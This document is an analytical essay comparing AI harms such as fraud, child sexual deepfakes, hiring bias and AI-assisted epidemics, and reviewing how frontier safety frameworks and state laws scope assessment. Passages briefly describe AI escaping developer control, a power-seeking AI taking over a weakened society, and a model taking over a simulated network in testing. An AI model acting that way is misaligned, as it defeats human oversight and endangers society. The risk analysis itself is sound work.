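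Harassment and discrimination can't be ranked by total harm because there are no totals for them, but the same weights apply to individual cases. If a job applicant loses $500 because of a biased model, 13% of that loss counts under the weight for badly hurt victims. A much larger share would count for the Dutch families who lost their homes after false accusations of fraud, and prioritarians would add more weight for those who were already poor.

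With either weight, the comparison still depends on how likely an epidemic is, which is uncertain. The low estimate of harm from epidemics is $1.4 billion a year. Extra weight for large events raises it to $14 billion, while extra weight for badly hurt victims leaves it unchanged. In both cases, fraud and deepfakes still do more harm at their central values.

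## Giving extra weight to harm that cannot be undone

Severity weights depend on how large a harm is, not on whether anyone can repair it. A bank can refund a stolen $145,000, but nobody can bring back a victim who took her own life over a much smaller loss.

People call a harm irreversible in three senses. Some harms are final for the victim, such as a suicide or a faked nude that strangers have copied. Others are final for a whole society, such as extinction or a dictatorship that never ends. And some decisions remove later choices, even if they do no damage at first. For example, a company that publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot get them back from the people who downloaded them. A harm can be irreversible in one sense but not another. An epidemic that killed a million people would be final for them, but society would recover.

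In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) describes two ways a step can be irreversible. It can take away flexibility that people may need once they know more, or it can destroy something with no real substitute, such as a species. He finds these meanings more useful than the broad sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way, as when someone plays tennis instead of working and never gets that afternoon back. He does not think that an irreplaceable thing is infinitely valuable, or that its uniqueness settles how much to spend on protecting it.

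### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of flexibility when someone wants to develop wild land. If development is permanent and the land might turn out to be more valuable wild, waiting to find out has value. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year for two years, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, attackers who can still use it in the second year will do $15 billion of damage. Tests will show by the end of the first year whether it is dangerous.

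| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $2 billion | −$13 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, publish only if safe | $1 billion | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| Run it on the company's servers, withdraw it if dangerous | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 billion |

Waiting is better than publishing now by $0.4 billion, so it would be worth paying up to $400 million for the tests. Without the tests, waiting would be worth nothing, because publishing a year later would have an expected value of −$0.5 billion. An analyst who compares only publishing now with never publishing would publish now. Economists call the value of the information gained by delay *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it arises when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

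This is ordinary expected value, calculated with the later decision included, and it requires no extra moral weight for irreversible harm. But leaving out the later decision has the same effect as giving the harm too little weight. If the only choice is to publish now or never, publishing looks worthwhile as long as the possible damage is below $20 billion. If waiting is also an option, the limit falls to $11 billion. An analyst who ignored the option to wait would have to multiply the damage by about 1.8 to reach the right decision.

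Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This is only partly true for AI, because laboratory tests can reveal some dangers before release, but others may appear only when millions of people use a model. If public use were the only way to learn, the company would learn nothing by waiting, and publishing now would be $0.5 billion better than waiting. Running the model on the company's own servers would still be better than either, provided the company could withdraw it before the damage occurred and nobody stole it first.

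### Precaution and its price

Many environmental agreements already single out irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein develops this into an *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. When regulators don't know the likelihood or size of an irreversible loss, they should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it. He sums this up as "act, then learn". For climate change, that could mean cutting emissions before the evidence is complete. The equivalent for AI would be restricting a model before anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

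Sunstein has also proposed a *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases. His reasons are that people tend not to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected harm, and that sometimes nobody can give the probability. Both reasons apply to AI-assisted epidemics, where the high estimate of expected harm is about 500 times the low one.

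But he sets limits on these ideas and admits that the principle for irreversible harm is vague. The ability to act later is worth only a finite sum, and regulators may never need it. Delay also causes irreversible losses. If drilling for oil in Alaska starts five years late, people who needed the oil in those years go without it. In the invented example, waiting forgoes $1 billion of benefits, equivalent to about 70 deaths. If the model would have helped doctors save 70 patients that year, their deaths would be as irreversible as deaths in an epidemic.

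### Weitzman's result

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a more radical conclusion about worst cases. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee a little extra consumption in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is *c*, each guaranteed extra dollar is worth

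β × average of *U*′(*c*) ÷ *U*′(1)

Here *U*′ is the benefit of one more dollar at a given level of consumption, and β reduces the weight of future benefits. A dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. In a common version of the model, *U*′(*c*) is 1/*c*², so people with a tenth of today's consumption value another dollar 100 times as much as people do today.

Now suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is half as likely as the one before. Each step then adds 50 times as much to the average as the previous step, and the average grows without limit. Weitzman showed that something like this happens whenever we have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited records. We cannot determine the probability of extreme events from past experience, so the probability we assign to more and more extreme events shrinks too slowly to offset the growing harm. He called this result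 the *dismal theorem*.

Weitzman put a price on the loss of civilization, much like the value of a statistical life, to get a finite answer rather than conclude that society should spend everything it has. The answer depended heavily on that price. In one of his examples, it would be worth giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

He thought the theorem might also apply to pandemics and "runaway computer systems", although his intuition was that climate change was more worrying. Part of his reasoning was that there is better evidence about some dangers than others. Astronomers can track asteroids and estimate how often large ones have hit the Earth. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so by his test they look more like climate change than asteroids.

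In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the critics' objections into three groups. Some critics argue that the infinite value applies only to the first tiny sum people set aside. Once that sum guarantees a small future income, consumption cannot fall to zero and the value of saving more is finite. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee such an income, which is also true of any test of an AI model.

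To show that the problem can remain without such a guarantee, Millner uses a simple climate model in which cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out. The theorem's infinities then disappear only if

*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1)

The number *g* measures how fast the probability of extreme warming falls, γ how steeply damage rises with temperature, and η how fast a dollar gains value as people get poorer. If *g* and γ are both 2, η must be below 1.5. Respected choices of η fall on both sides of that limit. The British government's Stern Review of 2007 used 1, and Nordhaus's 2008 model used 2.

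Other critics doubt that extreme outcomes are as likely as Weitzman assumed. Millner accepts this objection to Weitzman's original model, but thinks an extended version can overcome it. He thinks the third objection succeeds, which is that Weitzman's welfare function treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. If that loss is very large but finite, the expected harm is finite too, and for plausible numbers the extreme tail has little effect on policy. People must then decide how bad a catastrophe is, which is an ethical question. Asking each person may not settle it, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total. Millner shows that this can make society's valuation infinite even when every individual's is finite.

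The estimates for AI already have such a limit, because a catastrophe cannot kill more than the 8 billion people now alive. Weitzman's theorem therefore doesn't make fraud negligible beside every imaginable disaster. It does count against Buffon's proposal to ignore probabilities below a fixed threshold. Weitzman's objection to treating a small and imprecise probability as exactly zero doesn't depend on the infinity. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

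### Losses without recovery

Nick Bostrom puts losses from which humanity can never recover in a separate category, *existential risk*, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Derek Parfit made the underlying point in 1984 by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants.

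Bostrom therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. As an absolute rule, this would permit any amount of suffering in return for the slightest reduction in existential risk. He also argues that trial and error cannot work for these risks, since nobody would be able to learn from the error.

His category is much narrower than tail risk. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population eventually recovered. Humanity could also recover from an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people, or from a worm that cost $150 billion. Fraud is recoverable too, so giving extra weight only to unrecoverable losses would not change how the three rank. Even the catastrophe in the forecasts, which kills a tenth of humanity, would leave more than 7 billion survivors. The extra weight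 would apply only to the part of that risk that leads to extinction or permanent collapse.

### Learning from harm after release

A more practical argument for prioritizing catastrophes is that frequent harms produce evidence that people can act on. When Grok posted millions of sexualized images, journalists and researchers noticed within days, and X restricted the tool soon afterwards. A company can correct a model on its own servers after release, but not after an extinction. OpenAI's criterion of irremediable harm makes a similar distinction.

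If this is right, finding a frequent harm before release prevents only the harm that would have occurred before it was corrected. AI-attributable fraud costs about $16 billion a year worldwide. Finding it before release would save $4 billion if companies could otherwise stop it within three months of noticing, or $80 billion if stopping it took them five years.

The record on fraud suggests that correction is slow. Americans have reported internet crime to the FBI for more than two decades, yet reported losses rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Chip cards seem to have helped against identity theft, but banks often bore those losses and could change the cards. Most scam victims bear the loss themselves, and no single company controls the phone call, the chatbot and the payment.

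Abusive imagery is also growing. Each image may harm only one child, but some of this harm is hard to correct because it follows from an irreversible decision to release an image model for download. An offender who has downloaded the model can keep using it whatever its developer does later.

Societies can recover from many catastrophes and prepare better for the next one. Companies could patch their computers after the worms of 2017, and governments could improve their defences after an epidemic that killed a million people. People can also learn in safer ways, such as through laboratory trials with harmless viruses. Weitzman noted that climate disasters unfold slowly, which leaves more room for correction than a biotechnology disaster might, although warming lags centuries behind emissions. The argument from learning is strongest for catastrophes that arrive fast and leave no chance of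 recovery. For other tail risks, learning from a disaster means suffering great harm first, but that harm is already included in their expected harm.

### Harms that are final for the victim

A suicide is irreversible for the person who died, even though society may learn from it. Someone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm should therefore give it to suicides among scam victims as well as to deaths in an epidemic.

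Deaths probably do not need extra weight. People already know that death is permanent when they decide how much to pay for safety, so the figure of $14.2 million per death reflects that. Doubling it would count permanence twice. It would also raise the central estimate for epidemics from $17 billion to $34 billion, while the estimate for stolen money would stay at $16 billion.

The estimate of $33 billion a year for sexual deepfakes of children assumes that the victims' distress lasts a year. If copies of the images kept resurfacing and the distress lasted five years, the harm from each year's new images would be $165 billion, nearly ten times the central estimate for epidemics. The surveys don't show how long the distress lasts, so a study that followed victims for several years would be more useful here than an arbitrary weight for irreversibility.

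### Small harms that build up

The argument from learning also assumes that society remains able to correct its mistakes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that frequent harms could gradually destroy that ability. She calls this *accumulative* risk. Most writers on existential risk instead describe a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control.

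In this scenario, many AI systems first cause limited disruption in different places. The effects spread because economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another. These effects then amplify each other, and society recovers less fully from each new disruption. Finally, a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed pushes the weakened society past a threshold, and it collapses permanently.

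Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has weakened trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

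One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is also evidence of resilience, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. The trigger in her scenario is also far larger than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The scenario therefore better supports a weaker claim, that frequent harms would make a large attack more damaging. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either.

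In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales explains in more detail how the harms might interact. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

To support the claim about interaction, he describes four ways AI could weaken a society's response to other problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that leaves the state less able to act. Repeated cyberattacks and other emergencies could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

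Bales then suggests how a weakened society could suffer a permanent loss. A few people or states could gain lasting control and protect it with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition could push companies and governments to give AI more and more decisions until humans could no longer take them back. An AI that sought power would also find it easier to take over a society that had already given it much of the control. Two of these outcomes don't require society to collapse, and life might continue under conditions that nobody could change.

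He claims only that all this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He sets aside the possibility that AI will strengthen cyber defence more than attack, and mentions only in passing that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. He shows how harms could reinforce each other, but not that they would do so faster than people could respond.

### What would show that harms accumulate

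A rising yearly total would not be enough, because losses can double without making society any less able to recover. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring across sectors and for computer simulations, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds are.

Researchers could look first for interaction. They could compare regions with different amounts of fraud and disinformation and fit a simple equation to some outcome, such as the time local services take to recover from a cyberattack:

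recovery time = *k* + *a* × fraud + *b* × disinformation + *c* × fraud × disinformation

If the harms simply add up, *c* will be close to zero. If *c* is clearly positive, each harm makes the other worse. The researchers would also have to rule out a common cause, such as poverty.

Slower recovery over time would be another sign. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other natural systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. The equivalent would be hospitals taking longer to reopen after similar cyberattacks, or trust in elections taking longer to return after similar hoaxes. The most direct evidence of irreversibility would be damage that remained after its cause had subsided, such as people still refusing to trust genuine calls from their banks years after scam attempts had fallen by half.

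Some findings fit this pattern but don't prove it, such as the rise in self-censorship among women journalists on social media. The harm would be reversible if they resumed posting once the abuse declined, but the loss to their readers would last longer if they had left journalism and nobody replaced them.

### How accumulation would change the ranking

If frequent harms make a catastrophe more likely, part of the expected harm from that catastrophe is attributable to them. This link would not necessarily raise the total of $3.1 trillion a year from the forecasts of mass death, which already cover every route to that outcome.

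| Share of the mass-death risk that depends on frequent harms | Amount added | New total for frequent harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $49 billion |
| 1% | $31 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $310 billion | about $360 billion |
| 50% | $1.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

A share of 1.6% would double the total for frequent harms. At 10%, frequent harms would do about 18 times as much expected harm as epidemics and worms combined, up from two and a half times without accumulation. Someone who rejects the forecasts can use a probability instead. If frequent harms add a 1 in 230,000 yearly chance of a collapse that kills 800 million people, their total also doubles. No evidence yet supports any particular share or probability.

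The rows of such a ranking would also overlap. Suppose a collapse requires both weakened institutions and a major cyberattack. Preventing either would prevent the collapse, so an analyst could attribute all the deaths to each of them, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

Frequent harms would not all rise by the same amount. Voice-clone scams may make people distrust genuine warnings, and harassment may silence people who report on abuses of power. A faked image shared within one school can devastate a child while having little effect on a country's ability to govern itself. Deepfakes of children are the largest of the frequent harms in the central estimates, but counting accumulated damage might add less to them than to harassment, which has no yearly total.

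## Deciding which harms frontier assessment should cover

An assessor needs to know how much harm one more team of testers would prevent, which can be a lot even when the total harm is small. The central estimate for sexual deepfakes of children is about twice the one for fraud, but that alone does not mean an AI company should test for deepfakes twice as much. If offenders use image models they have already downloaded, testing a new chatbot will not protect children.

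### What one more team would prevent

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

harm prevented = total harm × share traceable to frontier models × reduction that testing could bring

The share of harm traceable to frontier models excludes harm that people do with older, smaller or specialized tools. The reduction in harm from testing is small if the tests only confirm what the developer already knew, if the developer ignores the results, or if users can switch to another tool. Suppose there is a 25% chance that tests reveal a new danger, an 80% chance that the developer then blocks it, and a 25% chance that a blocked attacker finds no substitute. The reduction is then 25% × 80% × 25%, or 5%.

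The table applies the formula to a team of ten people who spend a year on one harm. The totals for fraud, deepfakes and epidemics are the central estimates, and the total for hiring bias comes from the invented example of 10 million job applications. The shares and reductions are guesses, because nobody has measured them.

| Harm | Total a year | Share traceable to frontier models | Reduction from one team | Harm prevented a year |
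|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted epidemics | $17 billion | 80% | 5% | $680 million |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | $33 billion | 5% | 10% | $165 million |
| AI-attributable fraud | $16 billion | 20% | 1% | $32 million |
| Hiring bias | $100 million | 50% | 10% | $5 million |

Fraud scores low because scammers have many substitutes for frontier models. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing message, and specialized programs clone voices. Testers also already know that the best models can do this, so another test would reveal little.

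Deepfakes have the smallest share because many offenders run customized models on their own computers. But a developer that runs an image tool on its own servers can block most such requests. A single tester would have found the problem with Grok in an afternoon by asking it to undress a woman in a photograph, before the chatbot produced some 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The test would have prevented harm only if xAI, Grok's developer, had acted on the result.

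The figure for hiring bias is the least reliable because the total harm is unknown. If the total were $5 billion, a team would prevent $250 million of harm, and hiring bias would rank second. That is a reason to spend some time measuring the total before leaving hiring bias off the list.

Testing frontier models does more to reduce the risk of epidemics because a novice who wants to make a virus has fewer good substitutes for these models. Developers have also acted on uncertain results. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as if it could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could.

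With these inputs, a team working on epidemics prevents about four times as much harm as a team working on deepfakes, although the total expected harm from epidemics is half as large. The deepfake team would prevent more if the expected harm from epidemics were below about $4.1 billion a year, or 290 deaths. This could well be the case, since the low estimate is $1.4 billion.

Each extra team working on the same harm also prevents less than the one before. If it prevents half as much, an assessor would assign the first three teams to epidemics, the fourth to deepfakes, the fifth to epidemics and the sixth to deepfakes. The ninth would be the first assigned to fraud. An organization with a staff of ten and one with a staff of a hundred could therefore agree on every estimate and still choose different harms to assess.

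This method works poorly for the forecasts of mass death because nobody knows how much a year of testing lowers the risk. At an expected harm of $3.1 trillion a year, cutting the risk by just one ten-thousandth would be worth $310 million, more than a team could achieve on deepfakes. But a year of testing might cut it by that much, by one hundredth, or not at all.

The value of a test also depends on how the company plans to release the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through a company's servers. Restricting access lowers the factor. Publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A danger therefore deserves more testing before a company publishes the weights than before it gives access to a hundred vetted customers.

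### What American state laws count

Current rules don't use this formula. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

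The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

Del Mastro's fake-kidnapping call would not qualify, because the loss was small and a person made the call. A fully automated scam that stole over $1 billion could qualify, because the law lists "theft by false pretense". Making a deepfake and unfairly rejecting a job applicant are not on the list, so they don't qualify no matter how many victims there are.

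The law doesn't define "incident". If a gang's AI agents stole $5,000 each from 400,000 people in one weekend, a court could treat the $2 billion loss as one incident or as 400,000. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

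Other states have copied the definition. New York's RAISE Act uses the same single-incident wording (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law with a "virtually identical" definition takes effect on the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

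Illinois will also require outside audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If the auditors follow the law's definition, they too will look for single disasters.

### What developers count

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability if the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is net new if it would not have been realistic with the tools of 2021. A sudden disaster can qualify even if society could later repair the damage, because the last criterion requires a harm to be only instantaneous or irremediable, not both.

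AI-attributable fraud fails these criteria. Even its worldwide total of $16 billion is far below the required hundreds of billions, and criminals staged fake kidnappings long before 2021. Deepfakes of children come closer to meeting them, because few classmates could have made a convincing fake in 2021 and nobody can retrieve every copy. They would count as severe only if OpenAI counted the victims together and treated lasting psychological damage as a grave injury.

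OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still applied the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to plain expected value. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, sets thresholds at "additional expected harm at severe scale", as Anterola and colleagues quote it. The framework compares this harm with what would happen without generative AI, which is similar to measuring AI-attributable harm. Expected harm could include many small attacks, but the threshold for cyberattacks mentions "high impact cyber attacks", which suggests the company has large ones in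 mind.

Anthropic's policy focuses mainly on severity. Version 3.2, from April 2026, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. It calls for a convincing argument that a model doesn't significantly raise the chance of "individual users or small teams causing catastrophic harm". It has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version postponed a decision on one, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

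In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" risk for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network more often than GPT-5.5 did, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no published commitment to hold it to.

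The same is true of most frequent harms. Developers test whether their models refuse to sexualize children and whether they treat social groups differently, and they publish some of the results when they release a model. But a poor result on bias doesn't oblige them to delay the release or add safeguards the way crossing a threshold for biological weapons does.

Even for the harms on their lists, developers rarely state how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, so nobody can check whether a million small harms would add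 up to a severe one. The scores are for written commitments, and companies may do more or less in practice.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice is broader. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, so a slight harm to millions of people could fit the definition. The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists other risks to consider, and its examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Developers still have to decide whether any of these is systemic for their model.

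In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. It includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Broader European wording has therefore added some topics to what OpenAI reports without replacing the company's own criteria.

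### Proposals for a wider scope

Frontier assessment could cover frequent harms by basing its threshold on total harm per year instead of harm per event. Fraud, deepfakes of children and epidemics would all meet a threshold of $10 billion a year at their central estimates, but none would meet one of $100 billion.

A yearly threshold also has to specify whether it applies to each company or to the whole industry. If frontier models account for 20% of AI-attributable fraud, the industry's share is $3.2 billion. Divided equally among five companies, that is $640 million each, so the industry would exceed a $1 billion threshold but no single company would. A company's total also grows with its number of users, so a safe and popular model could exceed the threshold while a dangerous model with few users stayed below it. And because nobody can detect a $1 billion rise in cybercrime, regulators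 would have to rely on estimates of how much harm a model adds.

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest reading the EU Code more broadly. They note that companies' frameworks typically focus on single large events, while cybercrime does cumulative damage through many incidents. In their view, the Code's phrase "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" could cover AI that increases the number of smaller attacks. They argue that an increase in such crime could become a systemic risk by overstretching defenders and eroding trust in digital systems.

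The word "sophisticated" makes this reading harder to defend. A million phishing emails are a large-scale attack, but each one is simple. Common, low-skill attacks make up 73% of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' model, so a regulator who took the word literally would exclude most of that harm.

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have outside auditors cover any risk that they can link directly to what a company does or fails to do. Its list of deliberate misuse includes fraud, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. The proposal also covers emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. By the paper's assessment, company policies and the laws of California and New York cover misuse only partially, while the EU Code covers it fully.

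To check their categories, they reviewed the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because biased hiring could affect thousands of applicants without appearing in the database.

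The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine the company as well as its models. A model can be safe in one product and harmful in another, and adding a tool or slightly changing a filter can make an earlier test misleading. For fraud, an auditor could check how quickly the company finds and bans scammers' accounts, which may be more useful than another test of whether its model can write a scam. The audits would not cover *structural risks*, such as the loss of skills as people rely on AI, so they would miss much of the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

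A wider scope doesn't require testing for every harm before release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly. It reserves pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. This division works well for fraud and epidemics but less well for deepfakes, which are frequent but may also be hard to reverse, because a victim may never get the images back.

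### Reasons to keep the scope narrow

The strongest reason for a short list is that staff are scarce. In the worked example, a team that spends the whole year on epidemics prevents $680 million of harm. If it divides its time equally among all four harms, and a quarter of the effort brings a quarter of the reduction, it prevents about $220 million. Developers also have unfinished work on the harms already listed, such as laboratory trials with newer models and trained biologists.

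Other institutions can often do more about frequent harms than AI companies, which have no power over banks or online platforms. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and phone companies can block calls. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, which gives banks a reason to stop scams. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

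Some harms also depend so much on how people use a model that a laboratory test can miss them. In the mortgage audit, for example, the racial gap depended on the model's instructions. An employer screening job applicants with the same model might give it good instructions, bad ones or none, and might reject half of all applicants or only a few. The employer and the company that sells the hiring software know these details, but the model's developer usually doesn't.

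These arguments are weaker than they appear because they apply to catastrophes too. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers, and software makers can fix the flaws that worms exploit. If the existence of better-placed institutions were enough to exclude a harm from assessment, epidemics and worms might have to be excluded too. Developers can also see what users ask for, which regulators cannot, and a single correction to a model reaches every product built on it.

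A short list can also leave out catastrophes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. An assessor who wants to protect against the worst outcomes therefore has a reason to keep some staff free for open-ended testing, even if the assessor leaves fraud and discrimination off the list.

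### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harm

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, as Bender and other critics argue. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits.

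Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that concern about one danger automatically reduces concern about another. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

A study of how people respond to headlines doesn't show how companies and governments divide their money. Even if people can worry about two things at once, specialists have limited hours to divide between tests. Reading a few headlines may also have less effect than years of speeches by the heads of AI companies. To test whether warnings about extinction divert institutions' resources from other harms, researchers could track budgets, job advertisements and legislators' time before and after prominent warnings.

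Raza has evidence of misdirected effort in one field, deepfake detection. Researchers concentrated on videos of public figures because they feared these would decide elections. The United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union held major elections in 2024, and Raza found no documented case of a fake video changing the result. Journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes, without using detection tools.

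Other harms grew in the meantime. In August 2024, South Korea discovered sexual deepfakes at more than 500 schools, with thousands of victims. Raza found only one paper on detecting intimate images made by peers. Raza also found 111 papers on cloned voices, but almost all of them tested recordings made in advance, which does little to help someone decide during a phone call whether a relative is really in danger.

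Raza gives three reasons why researchers kept working on the wrong problem. It is easier to publish with an established test set, and ten of the 13 most widely cited sets contain videos of public figures. Data on the worst harms is hard or illegal to share. And one fake video of a president attracts more news coverage and funding than thousands of faked images of schoolchildren.

Frontier assessors face similar pressures. In most countries, testers commit a crime if they generate sexual images of children to check whether a model can produce them, although the British government proposed an exception for authorized testers in November 2025. Tests with an established method are also easier to repeat and publish than new ones, whether or not they address the greatest harm. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against examining "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant".

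But Raza's evidence doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the neglect. The researchers focused on political misinformation, which many people would call a present harm. The count also missed some work because its search terms found few papers from computer security conferences. And one year of elections without a disaster is weak evidence about a rare event. The stronger finding is that researchers kept neglecting intimate images and live phone scams after the harm was visible.

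### The harms under each framing

The table compares the main harms by plain expected value, with extra weight for severity, and with extra weight for irreversibility. All amounts are central yearly estimates. Where the severity column has two figures, the first gives extra weight to large events and the second to badly hurt victims.

| Harm | Plain expected value | Extra weight for severity | Extra weight for irreversibility |
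|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributable fraud | $16 billion | $16 billion or $4 billion | Little change, since money can be repaid |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | $33 billion | $33 billion or $9 billion | $165 billion if distress lasts five years |
| Harassment | No total | Higher for victims who become ill | Higher if victims leave public life for good |
| Discriminatory decisions | No total | Higher for families who lose their homes | Higher if victims never recover their careers |
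| AI-assisted epidemics | $17 billion | $170–280 billion or $17 billion | Little change, since society would recover |
| AI-enabled computer worms | $3 billion | $11 billion or under $1 billion | Little change, since companies can repair systems |
| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | $3.1 trillion | $190 trillion or $3.1 trillion | Higher only for extinction or permanent collapse |

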